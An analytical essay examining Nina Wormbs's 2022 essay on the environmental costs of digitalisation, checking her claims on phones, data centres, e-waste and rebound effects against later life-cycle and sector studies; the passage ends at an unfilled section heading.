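# Nina Wormbs on the environmental and energy costs of digitalisation and AI

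## Nina Wormbs and the belief that digital technology is weightless

Nina Wormbs, who also publishes as Nina Cyrén Wormbs, is a Swedish historian of technology and a professor at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. She discusses the environmental effects of digital technology most fully in a short essay, *Det digitalas materialitet* (2022), available in English as *Digital Materiality* (2022). She argues that computers, phones and networks use a lot of energy and minerals and produce a lot of waste, and that people overlook this because they have learned to think of the technology as weightless. She discusses this belief before the amounts of material involved, and the order matters to her argument because she thinks that what people imagine about a technology influences which technologies they develop.

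### Career and the 2022 essay

Wormbs trained in engineering physics before turning to history, according to KTH's *Humanities important in a world of climate change* (2025). Her 1997 thesis for the licentiate, a Swedish research degree below the doctorate, traced the growth of Sweden's radio and television distribution network. Her doctoral thesis, *Who loved Tele-X?* (2003), dealt with conflicts over satellites in the Nordic countries between 1974 and 1989. On her KTH page, *Nina Cyrén Wormbs*, she describes those conflicts as a way to examine ideas of technology from a time when the satellite's future was still undecided. She then studied the radio spectrum, a resource that engineers have had to define and share out. From 2008 she moved towards environmental history, studying how scientists observe, calculate and communicate the shrinking of Arctic sea ice. Since 2019 she and the rhetoric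 scholar Maria Wolrath Söderberg have studied how people justify not acting on climate change.

In 2013–14 she also ran an inquiry into digital radio for Sweden's minister of culture, and her report set out a plan for moving terrestrial radio from analogue to digital. By then she had been writing critically about such transitions for years. KTH's *Publications by Nina Cyrén Wormbs* includes a 2006 article on whether the change to digital terrestrial television was "natural", the chapter "Det digitala imperativet" (2010), another on technology generations and technology visions (2013), and "Nätet: Från hopp till hot" ("The net: from hope to threat", 2018). She has done less work on AI, but she contributed a chapter on new technology to the book *Livet med AI* ("Life with AI", 2018) and has taught on a KTH course on AI and sustainable development.

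An interest in what people believe runs through Wormbs's work. KTH's *Nina Wormbs*, the university's presentation of her chair, describes her as investigating people's conceptions of technology and how these affect technology policy. Her 2022 essay applies that interest to digitalisation. She wrote it for the yearbook of Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish foundation that funds research in the humanities and social sciences. The yearbook, "Efter digitaliseringen", was a box of six booklets. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *After digitalisation* lists the subjects of the other five as electronic identity, literature, meetings at work, the complexity of digital systems, and artificial intelligence. AI had its own booklet, by the philosopher Hans Ruin, which may be why Wormbs gives AI only one sentence in her main text.

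Her essay moves from the history of ideas, through energy, mining and discarded electronics, to how screens affect human relationships and even death, and ends by claiming that sustainability is not an intrinsic quality of any technology. An endnote explains that "we" throughout means the mainly Western middle class to which she belongs, among the richest tenth of humanity. This limits her claim about who finds the technology weightless to people who live far from the mines and the dumps.

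On 22 September 2022 the Gothenburg Book Fair put the essay on its programme under a blunter title, "Den smutsiga digitaliseringen" ("Dirty digitalisation"). Wormbs was to discuss the hidden consequences of digitalisation with Peter Alestig, climate editor of the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, with the literary critic Ingrid Elam as moderator. The announcement, Bokmässan's *Den smutsiga digitaliseringen* (2022), lists server halls, battery factories and the constant replacement of phones, and notes that digital technology is not automatically kind to the climate.

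Wormbs uses "digitalisation" to mean the ongoing spread of digital technology through work, services and daily life, at the scale of one device or of a whole society. She defines digital technology as technology that electronically stores, handles and presents large amounts of data in a short time. Strictly speaking, she remarks, a piano is digital too, because its notes come in separate steps, while a violin can also sound the pitches in between. Materiality is the physical side of digital technology: minerals, machines, electricity, labour and waste. Much of it is in data centres, buildings full of servers that store and process data, with their own power supply and cooling. Streamed videos, search queries and cloud services all depend on them, as Jungblut (2025) notes in *Data Centres Will Account for the Majority of Digitalisation's CO2 Emissions*.

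Dematerialisation means replacing a physical product with a digital service, such as a CD with streaming. Wormbs adds that people lose their feel for the object once it has gone from the shelf, and that something that weighs less seems to burden the climate less. Checking that impression requires a common measure, usually the carbon dioxide equivalent, which expresses every greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Emissions from a factory and a power station can then be added together.

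### Imagined properties

Wormbs writes that technology has properties that people can study and develop, and also *föreställda egenskaper* (imagined properties), which they can observe only in part. The English translation has "conceptualised characteristics", which is vaguer than the Swedish. An imagined property can be real, but the belief in it goes beyond what anyone has checked. She thinks such beliefs matter greatly in practice because they direct money and effort towards some technologies and away from others.

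She finds three of these properties in the word "digital" itself. A digital signal is a stream of ones and zeros, so it seems clean, with no room for ambiguity or dirt. This cleanness carries over to products, as the crackle disappears from recorded music and the television picture turns sharp. What is clean also seems efficient, because digital technology can save bandwidth or energy compared with the analogue technology before it. It can also save money, she says, provided that nobody uses up the room the saving creates. Finally, it seems correct, because each unit is either a one or a zero and the system can repair errors in the signal. (Here the translation has "truthful" for *korrekt*, which is misleading, since a signal can arrive without errors and still carry a false statement.) Wormbs thinks this correctness makes the technology attractive to a society that wants control and order.

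Most engineers would reply that much of this is true. Error correction works, and digital broadcasting does save bandwidth. Wormbs does not deny this, but she objects when people move from the signal to society, where she finds digitalisation marked by a lack of clarity. Logicians call this mistake the fallacy of composition, though she does not use the term. It means assuming that a whole must share the properties of its parts. A clean signal does not mean that the factory that made the receiver was clean, and even perfectly efficient transmission does not determine how many transmissions there will be.

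Wormbs also describes users' expectations, drawing partly on the computer scientist Chris Preist and his colleagues. Users will not accept interruptions. They want an immediate response, everywhere and at high resolution, and they want to keep their data and move them between services. In her account, beliefs and expectations reinforce each other and together drive the technology in a direction where questions of sustainability are almost entirely invisible.

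Wormbs gives the fourth imagined property, immateriality, its own chapter. Her main example is Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the best-known promoters of digital technology in the 1990s. She reports that in *Being Digital* (1995) he described the technology as weightless and frictionless, and said it had tamed the atom. She also quotes him at second hand, in a phrase that reads "unavoidable and unstoppable" in *Digital Materiality*. The wording seems to have changed in translation into Swedish and back. The blog post *OK, Negroponte* (2020) gives the sentence as "the change from atoms to bits is irrevocable and unstoppable". This differs slightly in meaning, because a change that nobody can undo may still have been avoidable.

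Negroponte's own claim was also narrower than the summary suggests. In a passage that Elon University reproduces in a collection of predictions, he wrote of "the global movement of weightless bits at the speed of light", and argued that a company's future depended on whether it could deliver its product in digital form. He then made an exception for businesses that sell physical things, whose products would not have "bits standing in for atoms". His point was about commerce, and he was calling the product in transit weightless, which is compatible with heavy machinery at both ends of the cable. He can fairly be criticised for leaving that machinery out, since little in the passage would stop readers from taking "weightless" as a description of the whole system. The blogger, writing in April 2020, when the pandemic had pushed much of life online, had heard from a friend in the industry that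 data centres were running uncomfortably full and telecoms companies were borrowing hardware from one another. From this anecdote, the blogger concluded that the limit then was atoms, the other half of Negroponte's distinction.

Wormbs suggests that the image of weightlessness has lasted because so much of the technology is out of sight. Electricity is similar, since people see the lamp and not the power station. But digital users do not even know where their information is stored or which route it takes through the network, and this is part of what makes the system flexible. That flexibility makes it seem the opposite of heavy industry, and the word "cloud" adds to the impression.

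Wormbs's evidence for the belief comes from people who were promoting the technology, and she has no survey of what ordinary users think. But other scholars have noticed the same assumption. In *Computing and the Environment*, the article from which she takes the Negroponte quotation, Ensmenger and Slayton (2017) observe that much of the academic literature on the information society treats immateriality as that society's defining characteristic. They point instead to the minerals in devices and the energy and water that data centres need. If scholars of the subject made the assumption, it is at least plausible that phone buyers did too.

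### From progress to the digital imperative

Wormbs traces the belief that digital technology is weightless to the idea of progress, which has older roots but took a new form with the industrial changes of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Railways shortened journeys, the telegraph sped up news and diplomacy, water mains and sewers improved life in the towns, and radio seemed like magic. These changes supported the story that progress comes chiefly from science and technology, and governments invested in research on the same assumption after the Second World War. She argues that the story carried over to digital technology and became more optimistic, partly because computers are so general and work at every scale, from the smallest device to the satellite.

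Her recurring example is advertising. In spring 2021 the telecoms company Telenor ran a campaign in Sweden with the line "Change your mobile phone and be first into the future". In the film, a man wakes in a cheerful, contraption-like home, small flying robots help him wash, and he receives good news in the bath. The film ends by promising that anything can happen with 5G. One company's humorous advert is weak evidence about a society, but it is a well-chosen illustration because it presents the new phone as the way into the future, which implies that keeping the old one means staying behind.

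The names 3G, 4G and 5G also suggest evolution, as if each network had to follow from the last. Phone models and software versions carry rising numbers too. Wormbs calls this view of change linear and teleological, meaning that history appears to be heading for a known goal. On this view, one can extend the curve to see what to do next, and a country that moves quickly enough may even get ahead of history.

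This is the background to the "digital imperative", Wormbs's term since her 2010 chapter for the sense that digital development demands action from politicians and business. A politician who opposes digitalisation risks being called a reactionary. She notes that people can speak of a "digital cultural policy" even though "digital" here means only that the policy should be more modern and better than the old one.

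Swedish policy in the 1990s supports her point more strongly than her brief treatment of it suggests. In March 1994 the government appointed an IT Commission chaired by the prime minister, Carl Bildt. Its report that year was called *Informationsteknologin: Vingar åt människans förmåga* ("Information technology: wings to human ability"). For Wormbs, the wings evoke a new and almost weightless condition, even though the commission insisted that technology was a tool. In Internetmuseum's *Swedish government forms the IT Commission*, Ann-Marie Nilsson, a member and later the commission's first head of office, recalls its message that everyone had to be in on it.

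The political scientist Patrik Hall read a selection of Swedish official documents on IT from 1994 to 2003, and his conclusions in *Autonoma krafter och anpassade människor* ("Autonomous forces and adapted people") closely match hers. Hall (2004) concludes that the state's role in the 1994 report was to speed up a development that would come sooner or later anyway. He found the same main message throughout his material, that Sweden was in a revolutionary phase, on the way to a new society, and that nobody could influence the direction. The third Swedish IT Commission warned in *Changing Times, Changing Conditions* (1998) that if Swedes kept to the old tracks, developments would "catch up with us and carry us off". Hall acknowledges that he read only a small part of a vast official output and sometimes chose pointed quotations. He also records dissent, including a speaker at one hearing who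 complained that the whole conversation was being held in falsetto.

Hall finds it paradoxical that a state should have to speed up the inevitable, and compares this with the conflicting theories of revolution in Marxism. It is less contradictory than it looks, because a change can be inevitable for the world while one country's place in it remains open. The politicians Hall quotes were worried about Sweden's place. In a parliamentary debate on the government's IT bill, one speaker put the country's lead at six to twelve months and wanted to keep it. But under this version of the imperative, politicians can still decide only how fast to digitalise. There is no obvious point at which to ask how much digitalisation is worth having or what it will use up, and I think this is the real link between Wormbs's history of ideas and her concern for the environment.

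The Swedish documents support the imperative much better than they support the claim that people thought digital technology was immaterial. The commission used wings as a metaphor for human ability, not for weightless technology. By the end of the decade it was pressing for rapid construction of broadband, which means cables in the ground, so these policymakers knew that digital technology needed physical infrastructure.

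### Two readings of a rising curve

In the 1960s Gordon Moore, later head of the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on an integrated circuit was doubling every twelve months. This trend became known as Moore's law. It is an example of exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, so ten doublings make it about a thousand times larger. Wormbs points to similar laws for disk storage, bandwidth and optical fibre. Preist and his colleagues use the term "cornucopian paradigm" for a way of thinking in which more speed and storage are always available.

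Environmental researchers were drawing curves of the same shape. *Limits to Growth*, an influential 1972 report, used exponential curves for population, industry and food to illustrate a threat. In a 2015 paper, the climate researcher Will Steffen and his colleagues set twelve graphs of the natural system, including carbon dioxide in the air and ocean acidification, beside twelve of human activity, including water use, gross domestic product and international tourism. The graphs covered 1750 to 2010, and both sets rose ever faster after the Second World War, a pattern Steffen and others call the great acceleration.

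Here the steep curve is a warning, but Wormbs observes that in computing people admire it and treat the growth as an asset and a condition for further growth. An article from the time of the first IT Commission supports her observation. In *Informationsteknologin kräver avregleringar* ("Information technology requires deregulation"), Unckel reports that computer capacity had grown elevenfold in six years, which at an even pace means it doubled about every 21 months. Unckel presents this growth as promising, alongside the commission's goal of putting Sweden at the very front of world development by 2010.

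Someone can welcome the graph of Moore's law and fear the one for carbon dioxide without being inconsistent. Moore's law counts components on a chip, and a component is not a resource in the way that a tonne of coal is. Manufacturers fit more components on a chip by making each one smaller. If the number on a chip grows a thousandfold while the electricity each one needs falls to a thousandth, the chip draws as much power as before. Total consumption then stays flat if manufacturers sell the same number of chips and rises twentyfold if they sell twenty times as many, but the graph of Moore's law looks the same in both cases.

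The English and Swedish versions of the essay differ on this point. In the English, the metaphors around the digital "show that these are different types of curves", which sounds as if Wormbs agrees. In the Swedish, the metaphors only assert this (*gör gällande*), and she is plainly sceptical. Taken literally, the claim is right, because one curve counts components and the other measures the atmosphere. She would have done better to say that this difference proves nothing about the environment either way.

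A detail she mentions only briefly supports her case better. One of Steffen's twelve graphs of human activity was telecommunications, which combined landlines from 1950 with mobile subscriptions from 1980. A subscription is not a quantity of resources either, but it normally comes with a telephone and a share of a network, so it tracks the physical spread of the technology far more closely than Moore's law does. The great acceleration, the worrying side of her comparison, therefore already included digital growth. Computing professionals have since begun to describe their own field in similar terms. *Welcome*, the introduction to a 2025 special section on sustainability in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading magazine of the profession, describes a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of computing hardware, use and power consumption.

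Even so, the great acceleration alarms people because the two sets of graphs rise together. A growing urban population or more tourist arrivals would not be frightening alone. Including digital technology in that story requires a second set of curves showing the digital sector's own electricity use, mineral use and waste. These curves have to come from measurement because they cannot be derived from Moore's law.

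## What devices, networks and data centres use up

Wormbs takes a handful of figures on the digital sector's electricity, minerals and waste from other researchers and presents no curves of her own. She sets the figures beside short descriptions of mines, chip factories and discarded machines. She admits that the energy use of electronic products is hard to grasp, and thinks readers can more easily understand the materials and work that go into them.

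### Mines and clean rooms

Wormbs writes that a phone is full of metals, including some rare earths, which are difficult to obtain and mine. These metals often come from China or Africa, where companies and states run large mines and other people dig in holes in the ground. She writes that the work is often extremely hard and dangerous, with child labour and no protective equipment.

Rare earths may not be the best metals to start with. Ercan, Malmodin and colleagues (2016), in *Life cycle assessment of a smartphone*, studied a Sony Z5 phone with its headset, cable and charger. According to Ericsson's summary of the results, *Life cycle environmental impacts of a smartphone*, gold and copper mining dominated the toxic effects of the raw materials. Gold also contributed most to mineral depletion, followed by cobalt, silver and lithium. The size of these effects varied a good deal with the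 database the researchers used. Wormbs's general point about mining still holds, but these results give little support to her emphasis on rare earths. Her description also includes child labour, which this kind of environmental assessment does not measure.

Manufacturers make chips in clean rooms, which protect the components from stray particles. Wormbs points out that these rooms can still be dangerous for the people inside. In the early days of digitalisation, the plants, which she calls chemical factories, stood close to research and development. Silicon Valley suffered environmental disasters in the 1970s and 1980s, with poisoned water and serious ill health near the plants. She lists miscarriages, birth defects and a range of illnesses among the workers. Environmental laws, media attention and union activism helped to change the industry's practices, though companies responded in different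 ways. Her source is the historian Christophe Lécuyer's 2017 article "From Clean Rooms to Dirty Water".

Production then moved to places with low wages, where unions are weak or illegal, and Wormbs concludes that the work is still hazardous. The English version has "plenty indicates" this, and the Swedish is stronger (*det mesta tyder på*, "most things suggest"), but she cites no study for it. She observes that very few manufacturers can guarantee fair and environmentally sound mining and production. The lack of a guarantee does not prove harm in any particular factory, but her inference is plausible because unions helped change Silicon Valley and have little power in the places she describes.

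### Where an assessment stops

A life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from extraction and manufacture through use to disposal. Researchers first choose a functional unit, the service to which the result refers. For the Sony phone, this was three years of representative use, with accessories. They then decide which processes to include, estimate the materials and energy each needs, and convert the emissions into a common unit such as carbon dioxide equivalent. Ercan and colleagues included data-centre services but excluded the development of apps outside Sony, and a different choice of processes would have given a different figure for the same phone.

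The method supports Wormbs's warning against judging a product by its weight. Production caused over 80 per cent of the Sony phone's climate effect, and the integrated circuits alone caused about two-thirds of that. The circuits and their boards weigh 13 of the phone's roughly 143 grams, so more than half of the climate effect came from parts that make up less than a tenth of the weight.

Her first case is the e-book, for which she relies on a 2011 study by Åsa Moberg and colleagues. An e-reader has a large environmental impact at the start and a small one for each further book, while every printed book has its own production impact. If, for illustration, making the e-reader emitted as much as making thirty paper books, and downloads emitted almost nothing, the e-reader would have lower emissions only after the thirtieth book, and later still if several people would have shared the printed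 copies. Wormbs also mentions recycling and people who print out parts of the text. She suspects that such conditional answers have kept the research out of the headlines.

Streaming is harder to assess because the listener shares almost all the equipment with other people. Wormbs cites Tova Billstein and her colleagues, who found no consensus on how to measure the effects of network traffic or on what to include. A common shortcut is to multiply the data by a fixed amount of electricity per gigabyte. Ericsson's *ICT used about 4% of the global electricity in the use stage* (2025) reports that data traffic grew about fortyfold between 2007 and 2020, while the sector's electricity use, excluding connected objects such as smart meters, stayed almost level. Applying the 2007 figure per gigabyte to 2020 traffic would therefore give far too high an estimate. Ericsson's definition of the sector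 also excludes television sets, so its total covers only part of the electricity used to stream a film to one.

Wormbs uses Spotify as her example of missing data. She writes that nobody can make a life-cycle assessment of whether its service is more sustainable than radio or a CD, because the company does not release the necessary information, including its energy use. Researchers have to approximate, as Jussi Kangas and Ella Söderberg did in a 2019 bachelor's thesis at KTH. Wormbs is right that outsiders cannot check the comparison properly without the company's data, but she goes too far in saying that an assessment is impossible. If streaming came out better than the CD even on the most pessimistic assumption about Spotify's servers, the missing data would not change the answer. Even with the data, researchers would still have to decide how much of the impact of the network and the listener's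 phone to attribute to a song.

Even a careful assessment leaves something out, because every supplier has its own suppliers and researchers have to stop somewhere. Freitag, Berners-Lee and colleagues (2021) call this truncation error in *The real climate and transformative impact of ICT*. They reviewed the main studies of information and communication technology (ICT) and estimated that the sector, including televisions, produced 1.8 to 2.8 per cent of global emissions in 2020. When they used economic data to estimate the missing parts of the supply chain, the range rose to 2.1 to 3.9 per cent.

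### Two years with a phone, or four

Wormbs takes her phone figures from Belkhir and Elmeligi (2018), in *Assessing ICT global emissions footprint*. Making an iPhone 6 emits 50 to 80 kg of carbon dioxide equivalents, and a normal year's use about 5 kg. To get the cost of a year with the phone, one divides the production figure by the number of years and adds the 5 kg:

- Over two years, production comes to 25 to 40 kg a year, so the total is 30 to 45 kg.
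- Over four years, production comes to 12.5 to 20 kg a year, so the total is 17.5 to 25 kg.

Doubling the phone's life cuts its annual emissions by a little over 40 per cent, which supports her conclusion that there is much to gain from keeping it longer. Her production figure is still about right. Planète Énergies' *Life Cycle Assessment (LCA) of a Smartphone* gives Apple's numbers for the later iPhone 13 as 64 kg over its life, with 81 per cent from production. That share is about 52 kg, near the bottom of her range.

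The assumption that people replace their phones every two years now looks out of date. Wormbs mentions advertisements that tell people they have a "right" to a new phone every other year, and Freitag and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed assumed a two-year life. In a KTH presentation, *Electricity use and GHG emissions from the ICT sector*, Lövehagen (2026) put the current figure at about five years, up from about three. She compared the 1.2 billion smartphones shipped in 2024 with some 7 billion subscriptions, which is a rough method because some people have two subscriptions on one phone. But if five years is about right, a phone accounts for 15 to 21 kg of emissions a year by Wormbs's figures, and the easiest savings from keeping phones longer have already happened. Keeping a phone for three years instead of two saves 8 to 13 kg a year, whereas keeping it for six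 years instead of five saves only 2 or 3 kg.

Wormbs also cites the 2018 study for the claim that most of the sector's emissions come from infrastructure, above all data centres and networks. This is consistent with the phone example, in which production accounts for most of the emissions, because the two claims divide up different totals. The 5 kg covers only the phone's own electricity, while the electricity that networks and servers use to support phones, computers and everything else counts as infrastructure. In McMaster University's *How smartphones are heating up the planet*, Belkhir summarises the projections for 2020, which were 125 million tonnes of emissions from smartphones, 85 to 95 per cent of it from production, and 764 million tonnes, about six times as much, from infrastructure.

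In the Sony study, the phone alone came to 19 kg a year, and to 62 kg with its share of networks and data centres. Adding the difference of 43 kg to Wormbs's figures gives a rough total of 73 to 88 kg a year for a phone that lasts two years and about 61 to 68 kg for one that lasts four. The longer life still saves the same number of kilograms, but that is now only about a fifth of the total. The exact numbers mean little because they combine two studies of different phones, but they do show that keeping a phone longer leaves most of the emissions from using it unchanged.

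### Projections and measurements

The infrastructure claim was a projection from old data. According to Freitag and colleagues, Belkhir and Elmeligi used figures from 2008 for data centres and from 2008 to 2012 for networks, and assumed that energy use would keep growing exponentially. In *ICT Sector Electricity Consumption and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, Malmodin, Lövehagen and colleagues (2023) have since estimated emissions for 2020, using measured and reported data from 150 companies. The table compares the projection and this estimate with Ericsson's figures for 2024, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalents.

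| | Belkhir and Elmeligi, projection for 2020 | Malmodin and colleagues, result for 2020 | Lövehagen, estimate for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User devices | 443 | about 435 | about 425 |
| Networks | 269 | 186 | about 200 |
| Data centres | 495 | 125 | just over 100 |
| Whole sector | 1,207 | 764 | about 750 |

The 2020 results add up to slightly less than their total, probably because the rows leave out companies' internal networks. Belkhir and Elmeligi projected 764 million tonnes for infrastructure alone, which happens to equal Malmodin and colleagues' total for the whole sector. The two studies have similar figures for devices, though they do not count exactly the same ones. Almost all of the difference between them is in infrastructure, and most of that is in data centres, where the projection was four times too high. Belkhir told Freitag and colleagues that his figure for data centres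 was an overestimate.

Malmodin and two of his co-authors work for Ericsson, which sells network equipment, and the fourth works for the telecoms operator Telia, so they have an interest in a low result. Freitag and colleagues objected to Malmodin's earlier work because some of the data came from companies under confidentiality agreements, so outsiders could not check it. They found no obvious conflict of interest in Belkhir and Elmeligi's study, which used only public sources. But a separate study by Eric Masanet and colleagues supports Malmodin's data-centre figure. It put data centres' electricity use at 205 terawatt-hours in 2018, which Freitag and colleagues convert to about 129 million tonnes. That is very close to Malmodin's number and far below 495 million.

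The newer study is weaker in its coverage. The company data account for about 80 per cent of network subscriptions and 55 per cent of data-centre electricity, but only about 35 per cent of emissions in the supply chain. For devices, the researchers work largely from market statistics and assumed hours of use. Their finding that devices cause over half of the sector's emissions therefore depends on their least direct measurements, although Belkhir and Elmeligi's similar total for devices makes it more credible.

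The best current figures contradict Wormbs's claim about infrastructure. Networks and data centres caused about two-fifths of the sector's emissions in 2020, compared with nearly two-thirds in the projection. Her emphasis on manufacturing is better supported. Ericsson attributes 36 per cent of the sector's emissions, and about half of those from devices, to making and disposing of equipment.

Her advice about keeping equipment applies to phones but not to networks. In 2020, running the networks emitted 155 million tonnes and making them emitted 31 million, so replacing an inefficient machine early can be worthwhile. In KTH's *Sweden's ICT carbon footprint detailed*, Dag Lundén of Telia (then TeliaSonera) said that the most modern equipment could in theory cut network energy use by 75 per cent immediately.

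Data centres used about 315 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, up from 223 in 2020, and Ericsson's *Decrease in ICT's carbon footprint slows down* attributes the increase largely to AI. But the emissions from running them fell from 95 to about 85 million tonnes, because companies reported more renewable electricity. In Lövehagen's slides, renewable electricity causes 0.03 kg of carbon dioxide equivalents per kilowatt-hour, compared with a world average of 0.54 kg in 2020. At that average, data centres' electricity in 2024 would have caused about 170 million tonnes, twice the reported amount, and infrastructure's emissions would have nearly equalled those of devices. Whether devices clearly account for more emissions than infrastructure therefore depends partly on how much credit companies deserve for the renewable power they buy.

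Wormbs touches on the same issue when she describes the data centres of Norrbotten in northern Sweden, which local politicians see as clean compared with the region's older, heavier industries. The politicians have a good case as far as operation goes, since the centres run on fossil-free electricity and use cold air for cooling, but this does not account for making the servers.

She also writes that observers expect the sector's environmental impact to increase sharply, "in line with the sector's own calculations". For this she cites Belkhir and Elmeligi, who are not part of the sector, in an endnote. They projected that ICT would reach 14 per cent of global emissions by 2040. Ericsson calculates that ICT's share of global emissions was 1.4 per cent in 2020 and 1.3 per cent in 2024, and expects the sector's total emissions to fall to around 700 million tonnes by 2030. But it expects electricity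 use to keep rising, from nearly 1,100 terawatt-hours in 2024 to over 1,200 in 2030. So the expectation holds for electricity, while for emissions it depends on how quickly power supplies become cleaner.

### Discarded equipment

Wormbs reports that the world produced 53.6 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2019, or 7.3 kg per person. She also cites a counter on the website of the Global E-waste Statistics Partnership, which shows how much has been produced since the visitor opened the page. She says it reached 177,834 kg while she wrote thirteen lines. At the 2019 rate, the world produces that much in about 105 seconds, which seems short for writing thirteen lines.

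The Global E-waste Monitor (2024) puts the world's e-waste at 62 million tonnes in 2022, or 7.8 kg per person. According to ITU (2024), the UN's telecommunications agency, this was 82 per cent more than in 2010, and the total is expected to reach 82 million tonnes in 2030. The previous edition of the Monitor had forecast 74 million tonnes for that year. The e-waste curve looks more like the great acceleration than any other curve for digital technology's physical side.

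The 2019 e-waste total of 53.6 million tonnes also includes washing machines and kettles, because the United Nations University (UNU, 2020) defines e-waste as discarded products with a battery or an electrical plug. Wormbs gives the total in a passage about phones and other devices without mentioning this, so a reader could easily assume that all of it comes from digitalisation. Her two explanations, planned obsolescence and the belief that people must replace their devices, fit phones better than refrigerators.

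Her claim that much of the waste escapes collection is better supported. The share with documented collection and recycling rose from 17.4 per cent in 2019 to 22.3 per cent in 2022. But total waste also grew, so the amount without such documentation still rose from about 44 to 48 million tonnes, if the two editions are comparable. Recycling also does little to reduce the need for mining, since ITU reports that recycled e-waste meets just 1 per cent of the demand for rare earths.

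The Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste signed in 1989 and in force since 1992, regulates how countries handle e-waste. Wormbs sees a weakness in its definitions, because people can stretch the line between waste and recycling. An exporter can get around the rules on waste by calling a load of old computers recyclable material. She adds that the waste does not end up in the sort of place where Telenor sets its advertisements, and a photograph in the essay shows a dump of circuit boards in Zhejiang, China. The global totals cannot confirm that e-waste generally ends up in such places, because they record how much waste has no documented treatment. Some of that equipment may be in repair shops or stored at home, like the old phones that Wormbs says people keep just in case.

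## Rebound effects and the claim that digitalisation is green

The digital sector uses electricity and minerals and produces waste, but it can also reduce the environmental impact of other activities. A video meeting can replace a flight, and sensors can help a factory use less energy. People who call digitalisation green usually have such savings in mind. Wormbs does not deny that they occur, but she warns that people tend to offset them by consuming more.

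### Savings that people spend

The rebound effect is the part of an expected efficiency saving that is lost because use increases. It is direct when people use more of what has become cheaper. In Wormbs's example, a more efficient engine makes driving cheaper, so people drive more. It is indirect when they spend the saving on something else. She points out that people with money left over are likely to consume more, and that easier shopping can have the same effect by leaving them more time. Indirect rebound is harder to trace. If a family spends its petrol savings on a flight, the petrol figures show a real saving, while the extra emissions are counted under aviation.

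Wormbs's example of online shopping with free returns mixes rebound with poor logistics. Free returns make it cheap to order more than one means to keep, which is a rebound if people then order more. But she also describes a small haulier with few vehicles, which may send a mobile phone a long way in a very large and almost empty lorry, as an endnote says happened to her. The lorry would waste the same fuel if people bought no more than before. She acknowledges that deliveries of online purchases can also be efficient.

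Computing has its own rebound effects. In *Digitaliseringens klimat- och miljöeffekter*, a report for Digg, Sweden's agency for digital government, Andersson, Lindmark and Sjunnesson (2023) say that word processors increased the demand for printers and so for paper, at least in the past. They add that slow processors and limited bandwidth forced programmers to keep their code short twenty years ago. As machines got faster, programs grew and needed more processing power. Wormbs remarks that people keep the same holiday photographs in six versions. She treats the copies as a kind of invisible waste, but they also fit here, because people have little reason to delete anything when storage is cheap.

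### Two lamps for one

Wormbs gives no formula for the rebound effect, but the usual one is simple:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

The expected saving is what people would save if they changed nothing else. Suppose a car uses 1,000 litres of petrol a year and a new engine needs 20 per cent less per kilometre. If the owner drives the same distance, the expected saving is 200 litres. If the owner drives 10 per cent further, the car uses 880 litres and the saving is only 120, so the rebound is 40 per cent. The owner would have to drive 25 per cent further to lose the whole saving. An increase in driving is therefore not enough to show that the better engine failed to save petrol.

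In her other example, the saving disappears because an LED lamp uses half as much energy as the old lamp, so people buy two. If the old lamp used 10 kilowatt-hours a month, two new ones at 5 each also use 10. The expected saving of 5 is lost, so the rebound is 100 per cent. She says people end up with more light and more waste. She calls this probably the best-known example of its kind, but she cites no study showing that people buy twice as many lamps. The result also depends on the new lamp using half as much energy. If it used a fifth as much, people would have to buy five to cancel the saving.

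Wormbs treats the rebound effect and Jevons' paradox as two names for the same body of research. The British economist William Stanley Jevons described the paradox in 1865, when more efficient coal technology had lowered prices and increased demand for coal. Strictly, the paradox requires total consumption to rise, meaning a rebound above 100 per cent. Her two lamps use exactly as much electricity as the old one, so their rebound is 100 per cent, just short of the paradox. A third lamp would bring consumption to 15 kilowatt-hours and the rebound to 200 per cent.

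With a rebound of 40 per cent, an efficient machine still delivers 60 per cent of the promised saving, while above 100 per cent the environment would have been better off without it. Wormbs treats the two cases together, so it is unclear whether she thinks digital efficiency saves less than promised or does harm. Other critics also leave this open. In *Digital Degrowth*, for example, van der Velden (2025) writes that rebound effects significantly undermine the efficiency gains of digitalisation, which could be true of a rebound well below 100 per cent.

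### E-mail and network traffic

Andersson and colleagues use e-mail to show how a rebound might work in digital communication. They cite Mike Berners-Lee, who calculated more than a decade ago that an average e-mail had one-sixtieth of the carbon footprint of a letter. Any saving therefore depends on how many e-mails people send. Someone who sends ten for each letter they would have posted has a rebound of about 15 per cent. At sixty the rebound reaches 100 per cent, and beyond that e-mail causes more emissions than the letters it replaced. Berners-Lee put a typical user's e-mail at 135 kg of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as driving 2,000 kilometres in a family car.

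They add that the footprint of an average e-mail has since fallen by a factor of ten, to 0.03 grams, while the number of messages has risen sharply. The factor looks wrong, because Berners-Lee's figure for an ordinary e-mail was 4 grams, more than a hundred times the newer figure. Only his figure for spam, 0.3 grams, gives a factor of ten. With either factor, people can now send far more messages before they cancel the saving.

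Measured data are available for networks. Lundén and colleagues analysed figures from large European telecoms operators, and Andersson and colleagues report that traffic tripled between 2015 and 2018 while the operators' electricity use rose by 1 per cent. Electricity use per unit of data therefore fell by about 66 per cent, and total use would have fallen by the same share if traffic had stayed at its 2015 level. It rose by 1 per cent instead, so the formula gives a rebound of just over 100 per cent. Members of GSMA, the mobile operators' association, reported 31 per cent more traffic and 5 per cent more electricity use in 2021, which gives a rebound of about 125 per cent.

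Both results nominally meet the strict definition of Jevons' paradox. But the calculation assumes that greater efficiency caused all the growth in traffic, when some of it would have happened anyway as people took up new services. It also overstates the expected saving, because much network equipment draws nearly the same power whether it is busy or idle. Electricity per gigabyte therefore falls whenever traffic rises, even without better equipment. The figures show that growth absorbed the efficiency gains, but not how much of the growth those gains caused. To measure that, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar networks or users with and without the improvement.

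### The industry's case for net savings

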